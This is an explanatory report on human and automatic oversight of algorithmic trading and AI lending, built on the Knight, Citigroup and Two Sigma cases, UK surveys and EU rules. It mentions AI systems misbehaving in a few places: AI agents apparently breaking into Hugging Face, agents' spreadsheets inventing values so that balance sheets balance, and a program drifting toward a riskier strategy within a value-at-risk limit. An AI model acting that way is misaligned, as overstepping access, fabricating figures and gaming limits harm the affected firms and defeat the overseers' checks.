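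The people who approved the system in advance did no better than those watching it. Knight's compliance department, together with business and technology staff, had concluded that the firm's controls met the SEC's requirements. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An accident in October 2011 might have prompted them to consider this. One of Knight's desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

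### Citigroup, London, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the software mostly followed its instructions, but the instructions were wrong. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London trading company a total of about £62 million. They set out their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

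On a bank holiday morning, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a Citigroup trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

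The trader did check the order, using a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down that morning and the software had substituted −1 for the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value. The check could no longer catch an error, but it looked the same as usual. The AI agents' spreadsheets had a similar problem, because invented values made the balance sheets balance.

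At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible. According to the PRA, 65 of them concerned hard blocks and the rest concerned soft blocks, which, unlike hard blocks, a trader could override. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. At the bottom was a warning that the system could not calculate the total value of the basket because market data were missing. The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

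Such windows had become routine. In an incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up that pointed to a software fault, and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with data and price limits. Earlier that year, internal auditors had reported that nobody in parts of the equities business monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks. If a trader sees 500 of these windows a year and only one concerns a serious mistake, clicking through the other 499 does no harm. The trader then learns to be careless, despite getting the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe.

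The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

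Together these controls caught about 94% of the basket by value. The execution algorithm also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day. It had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order, though this was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

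A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had one, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. An automatic limit needs no human attention when something goes wrong, but it depends on the judgement of the people who set it, sometimes years earlier.

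The staff monitoring the algorithms did not catch the mistake. The usual team was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. While the market fell, the desk's staff telephoned other trading desks, read the newswires and answered clients' questions about the drop, but did not connect it to their own firm. A third team used software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

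At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown that Citigroup had a bet of about $1.075 billion on a rise in shares. Instead it showed a bet of $800 million on a fall, and the figure was growing fast. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

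The failure at Citigroup was therefore one of verification. The trader had time to check the order before sending it and understood what selling a basket meant. Once the trader had a reliable sign of trouble, stopping the sale took three and a half minutes. That sign was a single number from a separate system, and the trader already knew roughly what it should be. The 711 warnings contained more information, but none of it was as easy to compare with what the trader expected.

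### Two Sigma and the altered models

In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that relies on computer models to choose its trades, over unauthorised changes an employee had made to its models' settings. Speed played no part in the case. The changes went undetected for a long time, although other employees had realised years earlier that someone could make them.

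When Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, the employee allegedly changed more settings to hide what he had done. The firm fired him in 2024, and prosecutors indicted him in September 2025. The charges were wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's review of such cases, *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). An indictment is only an accusation, but the SEC's case against the firm concerned its supervision and does not depend on his guilt.

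A supervisor who relies on results could easily miss such a change. If an altered setting reduced a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio from 2 to 1.5, she would need about 16 years to distinguish the drop from bad luck, even if she knew the old ratio exactly. The strategy would remain profitable throughout. If the change improved returns, she would have even less reason to look.

Yet a firm can easily check whether a model is running with its approved settings. If the firm approved a setting of 0.2 and the running model uses 0.4, a program that compares the two files will find the difference within seconds, and a clerk could read the result without knowing what the setting does. The check works only if the firm prevents the person who builds the model from altering the approved file.

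This makes the case poor evidence that models have become too complex for people to understand. The modeller presumably understood his changes very well. His supervisors had to guard against the expert who knew the system best, which is a much older problem than machine learning. More complex models probably make it worse, because fewer colleagues can recognise a suspicious setting.

Finding out who is responsible for a harmful act can also take far longer than the act itself. In July 2026, OpenAI took several days to establish that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

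### Successful interventions, and why we rarely hear of them

*Illusion of Control* (2025) draws on Knight and the Flash Crash to argue that human oversight of fast markets is often illusory. It recommends automatic controls that refer only ambiguous cases to people. The events at Knight and Citigroup support automatic limits on orders and losses, but they cannot show how often human supervisors fail, because regulators investigate accidents and seldom publish anything about those that people prevented.

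Reports on disasters don't show how often supervisors prevent them. Suppose supervisors in one market stop 990 of 1,000 serious faults a year, while those in another stop 10 of 20. Regulators in each market would then investigate ten disasters and write ten reports about people who missed the warnings. The two sets of reports would look equally damning, even though the first group stopped 99% of the faults and the second only half.

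The PRA's notice on Citigroup describes an earlier incident that staff managed to stop. In May 2021 a client's order went out of control, and the bank's systems began sending about 600 new orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. By 14:45 a Citigroup technology team had got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the client's original order by hand, which ended all the orders that had come from it.

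By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, that would have taken about 30 minutes, so the fault had probably been running for some 12 minutes before the exchange spotted it. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no warning. Earlier that year, the bank had asked its technology team to switch off some duplicate checks, and a software bug had also disabled the block on repeated orders and the checks on volume and price, leaving people to stop the damage.

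The fault closely resembled Knight's, since in both cases one customer order produced an endless stream of smaller ones. The Citigroup team stopped the order before investigating and corrected the cause within two days. Their task was easier because the exchange had told them about a problem with one share, whereas Knight's staff were looking at a mixed account with positions in 154 shares. The Citigroup team may therefore appear to have shown better judgement partly because it had better information.

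Some interventions make things worse. In May 2018 another Citigroup desk received a client's order to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of the same company at the closing price, so that the two sides would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. The staff saw only the rejected buy order, split it into two smaller orders and got one of them, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sell order until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. If the staff had not resubmitted the buy order, neither side would have traded.

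Hindsight also affects how we read the warnings. Investigators knew which emails mattered at Knight, but the staff had received them among all their other messages that morning. To judge whether ignoring the emails was careless, we would need to know how many similar messages had turned out to be harmless. The regulators had little reason to count those, since they were deciding whether the firms had broken rules on controls. Both firms settled, so no court tested the regulators' accounts against what the people involved remembered.

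The same bias affects the record of automatic controls. Enforcement notices do not normally mention the good trades that a limit blocked, or the many bad ones it stopped before anyone outside the firm knew about them. A fair comparison between people and automatic limits would need a full list of faults, including those that caused no loss, a record of who or what caught each one, and a count of false alarms.

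Firms hold some of this information. In January 2022 the PRA told Citigroup that it should have used its own history of incidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. But such records may leave out some of the most relevant events. In June 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading business could leave the bank unable to properly monitor when someone used a kill switch.

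## Surveys and interviews: what practitioners say they understand

Firms publish little about their near misses, so regulators and researchers often have to ask them what they know. The answers show how firms divide work between people and machines, and what their staff accept as an explanation. They are weaker evidence of whether staff understand their systems, because the surveys ask respondents to rate or describe their knowledge but do not test it.

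### One answer for a whole firm

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Of those that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% said they had "complete understanding" and 46% only "partial understanding". The survey had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, and these percentages are based on about 100 of them.

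Each firm gave one answer for all its AI, whether it had built the systems or bought them. The median firm had 9 uses for AI, and the median large UK bank had 39. If staff have a 95% chance of fully understanding any one system, and the chances are independent, a firm with 9 systems has a 63% chance of understanding them all, and a firm with 39 has a 14% chance. The larger firm is therefore much more likely to answer "partial", even though its staff understand each system just as well.

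The Bank attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which then made up a third of all uses. Most firms did have tools for explainability, the extent to which people can get a faithful account of why a model gave a particular output. Among firms using AI, 81% used at least one such tool and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs.

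Suppose a credit model gives an ordinary applicant a 10% risk of default. A low income alone raises the risk to 14%, missed payments alone raise it to 16%, and both together raise it to 30%. Low income therefore adds 4 points if we count it first and 14 if we count it second. Its Shapley value is the average, 9 points. Missed payments have a value of 11, and the two values add up to the full increase of 20.

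A different model could produce the same explanation. If low income always added 9 points and missed payments always added 11, an applicant with both problems would get the same risk and the same Shapley values. But an applicant whose only problem is low income would get a risk of 19% under the second model instead of 14%. A lender that refuses everyone above 15% would accept her under the first model and refuse her under the second. This is an example of Hall's objection, and a reviewer can tell the two models apart only by looking at more applicants.

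### Systems that firms build and systems that they buy

The Bank and the FCA published their next survey on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered the full survey. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, published while the survey was open, describes participation as voluntary.

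This time, the published findings separated firms' own systems from their suppliers'. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed, but only 24% did for third-party systems. According to Legal 500, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for the most important third-party systems.

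A supplier's assurances can be useful if they come with test results and a right to audit. Without these, a bank is relying on the seller's opinion of its own product, and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important came from third parties. Suppliers also update their models, so a bank that tested one in March may be running a different version in June. This helps explain why Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the points that firms now negotiate in contracts.

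The two surveys are hard to compare.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered in full | Different firms took part |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% | The mix of firms may explain part of the rise |
| Understanding | 34% complete, 46% partial | 77% relied on deep understanding for their own systems, 24% for third-party ones | The 2024 question asked for a single overall rating |
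| High autonomy | 2% of uses were fully autonomous | 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy | One figure counts uses and the other counts firms |

A change in who responds can greatly affect a survey's results. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of firms in the category that includes exchanges and payment companies. In a survey split equally between these two groups, 76% of firms would use AI. If insurers made up four-fifths of the next survey, the figure would rise to 87% even if no firm changed what it did. The actual change in respondents was probably less extreme, but this example produces almost exactly the rise in the table.

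The systems have also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, made up 56% of the systems in the 2026 survey. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of uses. Shapley values work much better for a credit model with a few dozen named inputs than for a system that summarises contracts. A firm could therefore have become better at explaining its old models while understanding less of what it now runs.

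Percentages of firms also give a small lender the same weight as a global bank. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the highly important systems in the 2026 survey, so whether those ten understand their systems matters more to the financial system as a whole than whether the others do.

### Testing in place of understanding

Some practitioners doubt that complete understanding is the right aim. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that validating a model by studying how its inputs lead to its outputs would become unworkable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted firms to put more effort into testing, monitoring and limiting what systems can do. They also thought agents made it harder to keep a human in the loop.

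The high-frequency firms in the AFM's sample said much the same about their trading algorithms. At the roundtables, though, participants also reported that risk departments, which check the work of the teams that build and use models, were still cautious about AI. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was necessary. The summary does not name speakers, so those who wanted less emphasis on understanding may have been the ones waiting for a risk department's approval.

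Monitoring can replace explanation only if firms do it, and the 2026 survey suggests that many do too little. Lewis Silkin reports that firms commonly reviewed systems before launch and required human approval, but were much less likely to monitor them continuously or review them again. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes similar gaps in an international survey of 300 banking leaders. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in a model's training data, and 42% had not defined kill switches for models that cross set limits. SAS and Microsoft took part in the research, and SAS sells risk-management software to banks, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

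For a lender, even real-time monitoring would miss the most important kind of drift. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 5% will default within a year. Chance typically shifts the number of defaults by about 7, so 70 defaults instead of 50 would be a strong sign that something had changed. But the bank wouldn't have the full count for a year, and by then it would have made another 12,000 loans. In the meantime, it can monitor who applies and whom the model accepts, but it can't yet check the model's predictions of default.

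In the same survey, 63% of the banking leaders said they would use a black-box model if it performed better than one they could explain. The question assumes the bank already knows which model performs better. A lender might need years to find out, and would have to use the black-box model in the meantime to collect the evidence.

In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (2022), Christian Borch and Bo Hee Min studied how staff at a trading firm tried to make sense of the predictions of its deep neural network. They found that the staff's explanations had both anthropomorphic elements, which treat the machine in human terms, and technomorphic ones, which bring people closer to the machine's terms. Borch and Min compare the relationship between staff and model with companionship between people and other species.

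Knowledge gained by watching how something behaves is hard to classify in surveys. A shepherd can often predict what her dog will do because she has watched it with many flocks, although she knows nothing about its brain. Someone who has watched a trading model for years may know that it usually sells before a central bank's announcement. By Brunnermeier's definition, this could count as understanding for questions about ordinary trading days, but staff would have to relearn some of the model's behavior after it was retrained.

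Describing a model in human terms can also mislead. A trader might call a model "nervous" when it cuts its positions, and expect it to calm down once the bad news has passed. But if the model is responding to high volatility, it will keep its positions small until prices stop swinging, even if the news is good. The trader could check her interpretation by running the model on past days that had bad news but little volatility. If the model did not cut its positions on those days, "nervous" was the wrong description.

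Borch and Min's account comes from a single firm, so it doesn't show how common such explanations are. It does suggest that "partial understanding" may mean anything from years of close observation to a quick look at a supplier's brochure.

### Fund managers who disagree about explanation

Two well-known managers of computer-driven funds disagree about how much explanation they need. Martin Lueck, a co-founder of Aspect Capital in London, will not hold positions he cannot explain. Cliff Asness, a co-founder of the American firm AQR, accepts patterns that are hard to explain if the evidence for them is good.

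Both positions are ways of filtering out patterns that worked only by luck. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 patterns, of which 20 are real, and accepts those with a t-statistic above 2. If it has enough data to give each real pattern an 80% chance of passing, it will accept about 16 real patterns and about 25 worthless ones.

The firm could then follow Lueck and require an explanation for each pattern. If its staff can convincingly explain 70% of the real patterns but only 20% of the worthless ones, most of the patterns it keeps will be real. Or it could follow Asness and require stronger evidence, such as a t-statistic above 3.

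| What the firm requires | Real patterns accepted | Worthless patterns accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-statistic above 2 | 16 | 25 | 40% |
| t-statistic above 2 and an explanation | 11 | 5 | 70% |
| t-statistic above 3 | 9 | 1 | 87% |

With these invented numbers, requiring stronger evidence works better than requiring an explanation, though it loses a few more real patterns. But the result depends on how well people recognise a false explanation, and clever analysts can think of a reason for almost anything. If they found one for 70% of the worthless patterns as well, requiring an explanation would discard real patterns without increasing the share of the remaining patterns that are real.

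The amount of data matters too. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 4 reaches an expected t-statistic of 3 in about seven months, while one with a ratio of 0.5 takes 36 years. Asness's standard is therefore easiest to apply to fast strategies, or to patterns that researchers can check in many countries and periods. Managers of slow strategies will rarely have that much evidence, so they have more reason to ask why a pattern should exist.

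Explanations can also help managers recognize sooner that a trade has stopped working, an advantage the table leaves out. For example, a fund might buy shares shortly before they join an index because index funds will soon have to buy them. If the index provider then stops announcing changes in advance, a manager who knows why the trade worked can drop it the same day, while one who knows only that it worked has to wait until the losses are too large to blame on bad luck.

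The two men may disagree less than they seem to, because "explain" can mean explaining a position or explaining the pattern behind it. Aspect is known for following trends. A trend-following program might buy wheat because its price has risen for six months, and anyone can understand that reason. It is much harder to explain why rising prices should keep rising, and economists still disagree about it. A manager who required that explanation too might have to give up trend-following.

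Amadeo Alentorn, who runs computer-driven share funds at Jupiter Asset Management, wants a "glass box" instead of a black box. He told DAS INVESTMENT in an interview (*Amadeo Alentorn von Jupiter*) that his team's models process 40 million data points a day to assess 7,000 shares. A team member checks the trades the models propose every day. He thinks AI that writes text is of little use for investment decisions, but his team uses AI to extract signals from transcripts of companies' conference calls.

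The daily check is real oversight, but the reviewer cannot inspect the inputs herself because there are about 5,700 data points for each share. Alentorn's system automatically checks them for values outside the expected range, so she can concentrate on the proposed trades. If the models proposed 200 trades, she would have only 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to notice that a company the models propose buying is being taken over, but hardly enough to reconstruct why they selected it.

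Fund managers also have a commercial reason to say they can explain their models, because clients are more likely to stay through a bad year if someone can tell them what went wrong. Managers have this reason whether or not they understand their models, so advertising a model as transparent does not show that they understand it.

### How close agents are to trading by themselves

In the 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

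The 80% figure covers only the firms that answered in full, 84 of which had deployed an agent. Among all 196 respondents, the share could be anywhere from 43%, if none of the other 91 had deployed one, to 89%, if all of them had.

The largest trading firms have also been cautious. The Chinese news service 凤凰网财经, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself. These firms presumably meant newer systems such as agents, because trading algorithms with learned components, like those the AFM examined, have made such decisions for years. A firm can therefore truthfully say that people decide its trades even though a learned model chooses the price and timing of every order.

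Nobody in these reports gave a date for autonomous trading agents, but the survey answers suggest that most firms do not expect to use them within a year. Bankers seem more willing to set a date for lending. In a survey that IT-Online describes, 76% of bankers expected large-scale autonomous credit and risk decisions by 2031.

Other surveys seem to contradict the Bank's figure on autonomy. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the Bank's survey. The difference is probably mainly due to the word "broad". A bank whose agent answers routine emails without approval could truthfully say yes to the Alliance and no to the Bank.

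"Deployed" is just as vague. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond a pilot. Some of the 80% in the British survey may have had only one small team trying out an agent.

The two figures of 2% for autonomy in the British surveys also do not necessarily mean that nothing changed. If 100 firms had nine uses of AI each, and 2% of those uses were fully autonomous, there would be 18 autonomous uses. Two firms might have all 18, or 18 firms might have one each, so anything from 2% to 18% of firms could have given a system full autonomy.

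### Testing what firms say about themselves

People often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write down step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower than the first, but the surveys of financial firms collect only the first kind.

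Experts can also report less understanding than people who know less. An expert who has studied a neural network for years may answer "partial" because she knows what she has failed to explain, while a colleague who has only seen a sales presentation answers "complete". If this happens often, the firms that claim the most understanding are not the ones that understand their models best.

The person who fills in a survey may not know which systems the firm is running. In the international survey, 92% of the banking leaders said that at least one language model in their institution had been built or operated outside formal controls, according to IT-Online. In the British survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies. Both can be true, because some staff may not follow the policies. Nobody can accurately rate a firm's understanding of systems it has not recorded. Firms in the British survey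 were also answering the authorities that supervise them, which gave them a reason to emphasise caution.

A regulator could instead ask staff to predict what their systems will do. For a credit model, it might take 40 past applications and change one detail in each, such as the applicant's income or the length of the loan, so that the model reversed its decision in half the cases. Staff would then say which decisions were reversed. If they guessed yes or no each time, they would get 20 right on average, typically give or take about three. A score of 27 or more would be good evidence that they knew something about how the model behaves.

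Staff could take this test without seeing inside the model, so it would also work for a supplier's system if the supplier let the bank submit its own cases. The bank could repeat the test with new applications after every update. A fall from 32 correct answers to 21 would show that the staff's knowledge had gone out of date, even if they still said they understood the model completely.

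## Rules that rely on human oversight, tested against the evidence

Under the main rules on automated trading and lending, firms must employ people with suitable knowledge, give them a way to intervene and back them up with automatic limits. None of these rules requires firms to test whether their staff can predict what a system will do. The accidents at Knight and Citigroup are better evidence for the automatic limits than for the tasks these rules leave to people.

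### What the trading rules leave to people

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the detailed duties of firms that use trading algorithms. Before launching an algorithm or changing it substantially, a firm must test it away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must employ enough staff with technical knowledge of its systems and strategies. Compliance officers need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must be able to use the kill switch or have direct contact with someone who can.

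While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch it in real time. The firm's systems must alert them within seconds of an unexpected event. Other controls are automatic. They block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set limits. They also disable a strategy that has repeated too many times, and it stays off until a designated person switches it back on. The kill switch must be able to cancel all the firm's open orders at once, but somebody normally has to decide to use it.

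The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. The brokers' systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Each broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule covers algorithm testing and staff knowledge in much less detail than the EU regulation does.

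Circuit breakers require the least human action in an emergency. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. People choose the thresholds in advance and decide how to trade after the halt.

The table also includes Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to some lending.

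| Rule | What the machine must do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Block orders outside set limits, send alerts, disable a strategy that repeats too often | Test and authorise the algorithm, watch it trade, decide when to use the kill switch |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Reject orders that exceed credit limits or look mistaken | Set the limits, review and certify the controls every year |
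| Exchange circuit breakers | Halt trading after a large price move | Choose the thresholds, decide how to trade after the halt |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Offer a way to override or stop the system | Understand its limits, interpret its output, resist automation bias, override or stop it |

A person watching a fast program can limit the damage but cannot prevent it. Suppose an alert appears after five seconds and the trader takes another ten to press the kill switch. At the rate of Knight's faulty router, about 22,500 trades would go through first and lose roughly $2.5 million. That is far less than the $460 million Knight lost, but stopping that quickly depends on the trader having clear instructions to stop first and investigate later.

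Automatic limits also have a weakness, because they control only what they measure. Brunnermeier gives the example of value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. If two otherwise identical strategies each have a disastrous day once every 200 days, but one loses €1 million that day and the other €100 million, they have the same value-at-risk, because the measure ignores how bad the worst 1% of days are. A program designed to maximise returns within such a limit could drift towards the second strategy without any intention to deceive, so somebody still has to notice that the limit no longer measures the danger.

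### Article 14 and the lender

Article 14 relies more heavily on the supervisor's judgement. Developers must design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a person does not have to approve every loan.

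In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for fraud detection, trading or lending to companies.

The field evidence on accuracy does not fit this division well. The suppliers who improved on a credit model's recommendations were lending to businesses, which the Act does not cover, while the underwriters who did worse than an equation were lending to individual car buyers, which the Act would cover in the EU. But the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a lender's profit is a poor measure of whether Article 14 works.

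The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to December 2027. Until lenders have worked under Article 14 for some years, researchers can test only the assumptions behind it.

### Abilities that the rules assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can recognise when the algorithm is wrong, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. In his earlier loan experiment with Chen, people could not judge how accurate a model was.

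He also argues that such policies can legitimise faulty systems. In an invented example, a lender refuses to use any model that wrongly rejects more than 5% of good applicants. A new model rejects 8% of them, but the lender adopts it because it expects its reviewers to correct half of these errors, reducing the rate to 4%. If the reviewers correct only one error in eight, the rate is 7%, still above the lender's limit. Without the promise of human review, the lender would have turned the model down. When complaints arrive, the developer can blame the lender, which had the final say, and the lender can blame its reviewers.

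Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Green wrote about government, where the people who suffer from a bad decision are rarely the ones who chose the algorithm. A trading firm, by contrast, loses money on many of its own mistakes. A lender is closer to Green's government agency. If it wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses the profit on one loan and never finds out, while the applicant may lose a home. Green's critique therefore applies more strongly to lending than to trading, although a trading firm's mistakes can also hurt other investors.

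In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, published a similar critique, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed. The table pairs each with a piece of evidence, mostly from finance.

| Assumption | Evidence against it, or qualifying it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Long-Term Capital Management's risk data did not include the turmoil of 1987 |
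| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Knight's router kept trading |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a tool that was meant only to advise them |
| The supervisor has the authority to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
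| People and machines do better together | They often did worse in experiments, but suppliers with private knowledge improved on a model |
| The supervisor has a workable way to override | Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the order |
| Explanations improve oversight | People misjudged a loan model with or without an explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | People did not rely less on the loan model when it performed badly |
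| The supervisor knows what to do | Knight gave its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect |
| The supervisor is able to do it | Citigroup's trader faced 711 warnings and could see 18 |
| The supervisor has the right intentions | Car-loan underwriters favoured risky loans just below a limit |

Single examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The most relevant study to Article 14 in the EDPS report is an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in recruitment and credit lending. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI, one version of which was designed to reduce bias, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fairer recommendations than the less fair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly.

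These were professionals, so inexperience cannot explain the result as easily as it can with online workers. A lender that wants fair decisions should therefore correct the model rather than count on its staff to filter out the bias. Reviewers also need a reason to protect applicants. Article 14 can give them information and a stop button, but they will have little reason to use either if their bonuses depend on how many applications they process.

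### Better ways to organise review

Developers can warn reviewers about automation bias, as Article 14 requires, but a warning may be less effective than letting them experience the machine's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced such failures during training showed less automation bias.

This training could continue on the job with a method used in airport security. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and screeners find out at once whether they caught it. A bank could plant faults among its loan recommendations in the same way, which would also give its officers a reason to stay alert. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, or officers would only learn to recognise the fakes.

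Another proposal is to have a second person check each decision. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work one after the other and reviewers who judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If each reviewer catches 60% of a machine's errors, two independent reviewers catch 84% between them, because both miss an error only 16% of the time. If the second sees the first one's approval and follows it, the figure stays at 60%.

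A second reviewer can still make the overall result worse. For example, a machine might be right 90% of the time, while each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of its good recommendations.

| Who can reject a recommendation | Errors caught | Good recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| One reviewer | 60% | 5% | 91.5% |
| Either of two reviewers | 84% | 9.75% | 89.6% |
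| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 36% | 0.25% | 93.4% |

If either reviewer can block a recommendation, the pair catch the most errors but reject so many good recommendations that the machine would do better alone. Requiring both to agree before they overrule the machine gives the most correct decisions, but it lets almost two-thirds of the errors through. A bank should therefore let either reviewer block a decision when an error could ruin the bank, and require both to agree for small, frequent decisions. Both calculations assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but colleagues with the same training may tend to make the same ones.

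### What people still contribute

Regulators want human oversight not only to catch errors but also to ensure that there are people who can answer for decisions, hear complaints, and act when something happens that the automatic controls cannot handle.

Accountability works best on the people who choose a system. Suppose a complex trading model earns €3 million a year more than a simple one but has a 2% chance each year of losing €200 million. The expected loss of €4 million a year outweighs the gain. A manager whose pay depends on this year's profit will probably choose the complex model anyway, because there is a 98% chance that the loss won't happen this year. If she knows she will have to answer for the loss, she has a reason to choose the simple one. Hall makes this argument when he says that a manager who prefers a complex model to a simpler one is responsible for whatever the difference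 between them causes.

The same pressure does little good when it falls on a junior employee who approves the model's trades but cannot choose the model, the screen or the number of alerts. The EDPS warns firms against using such people as scapegoats. It recommends that when a supervisor misses an alert, firms ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures did not help.

Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. EU data protection law gives them a right to human review of some fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore cannot always avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on it.

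Review on request has an advantage over routine approval because applicants have information that is missing from the model's data. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks 100 refusals at random can expect to find 5 wrong ones. If half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, perhaps because their file contains someone else's debt, and only 5% of the rightly refused do, she receives about 72 appeals. Of these, 25, or roughly one in three, concern real mistakes. The applicants also bring the evidence she needs.

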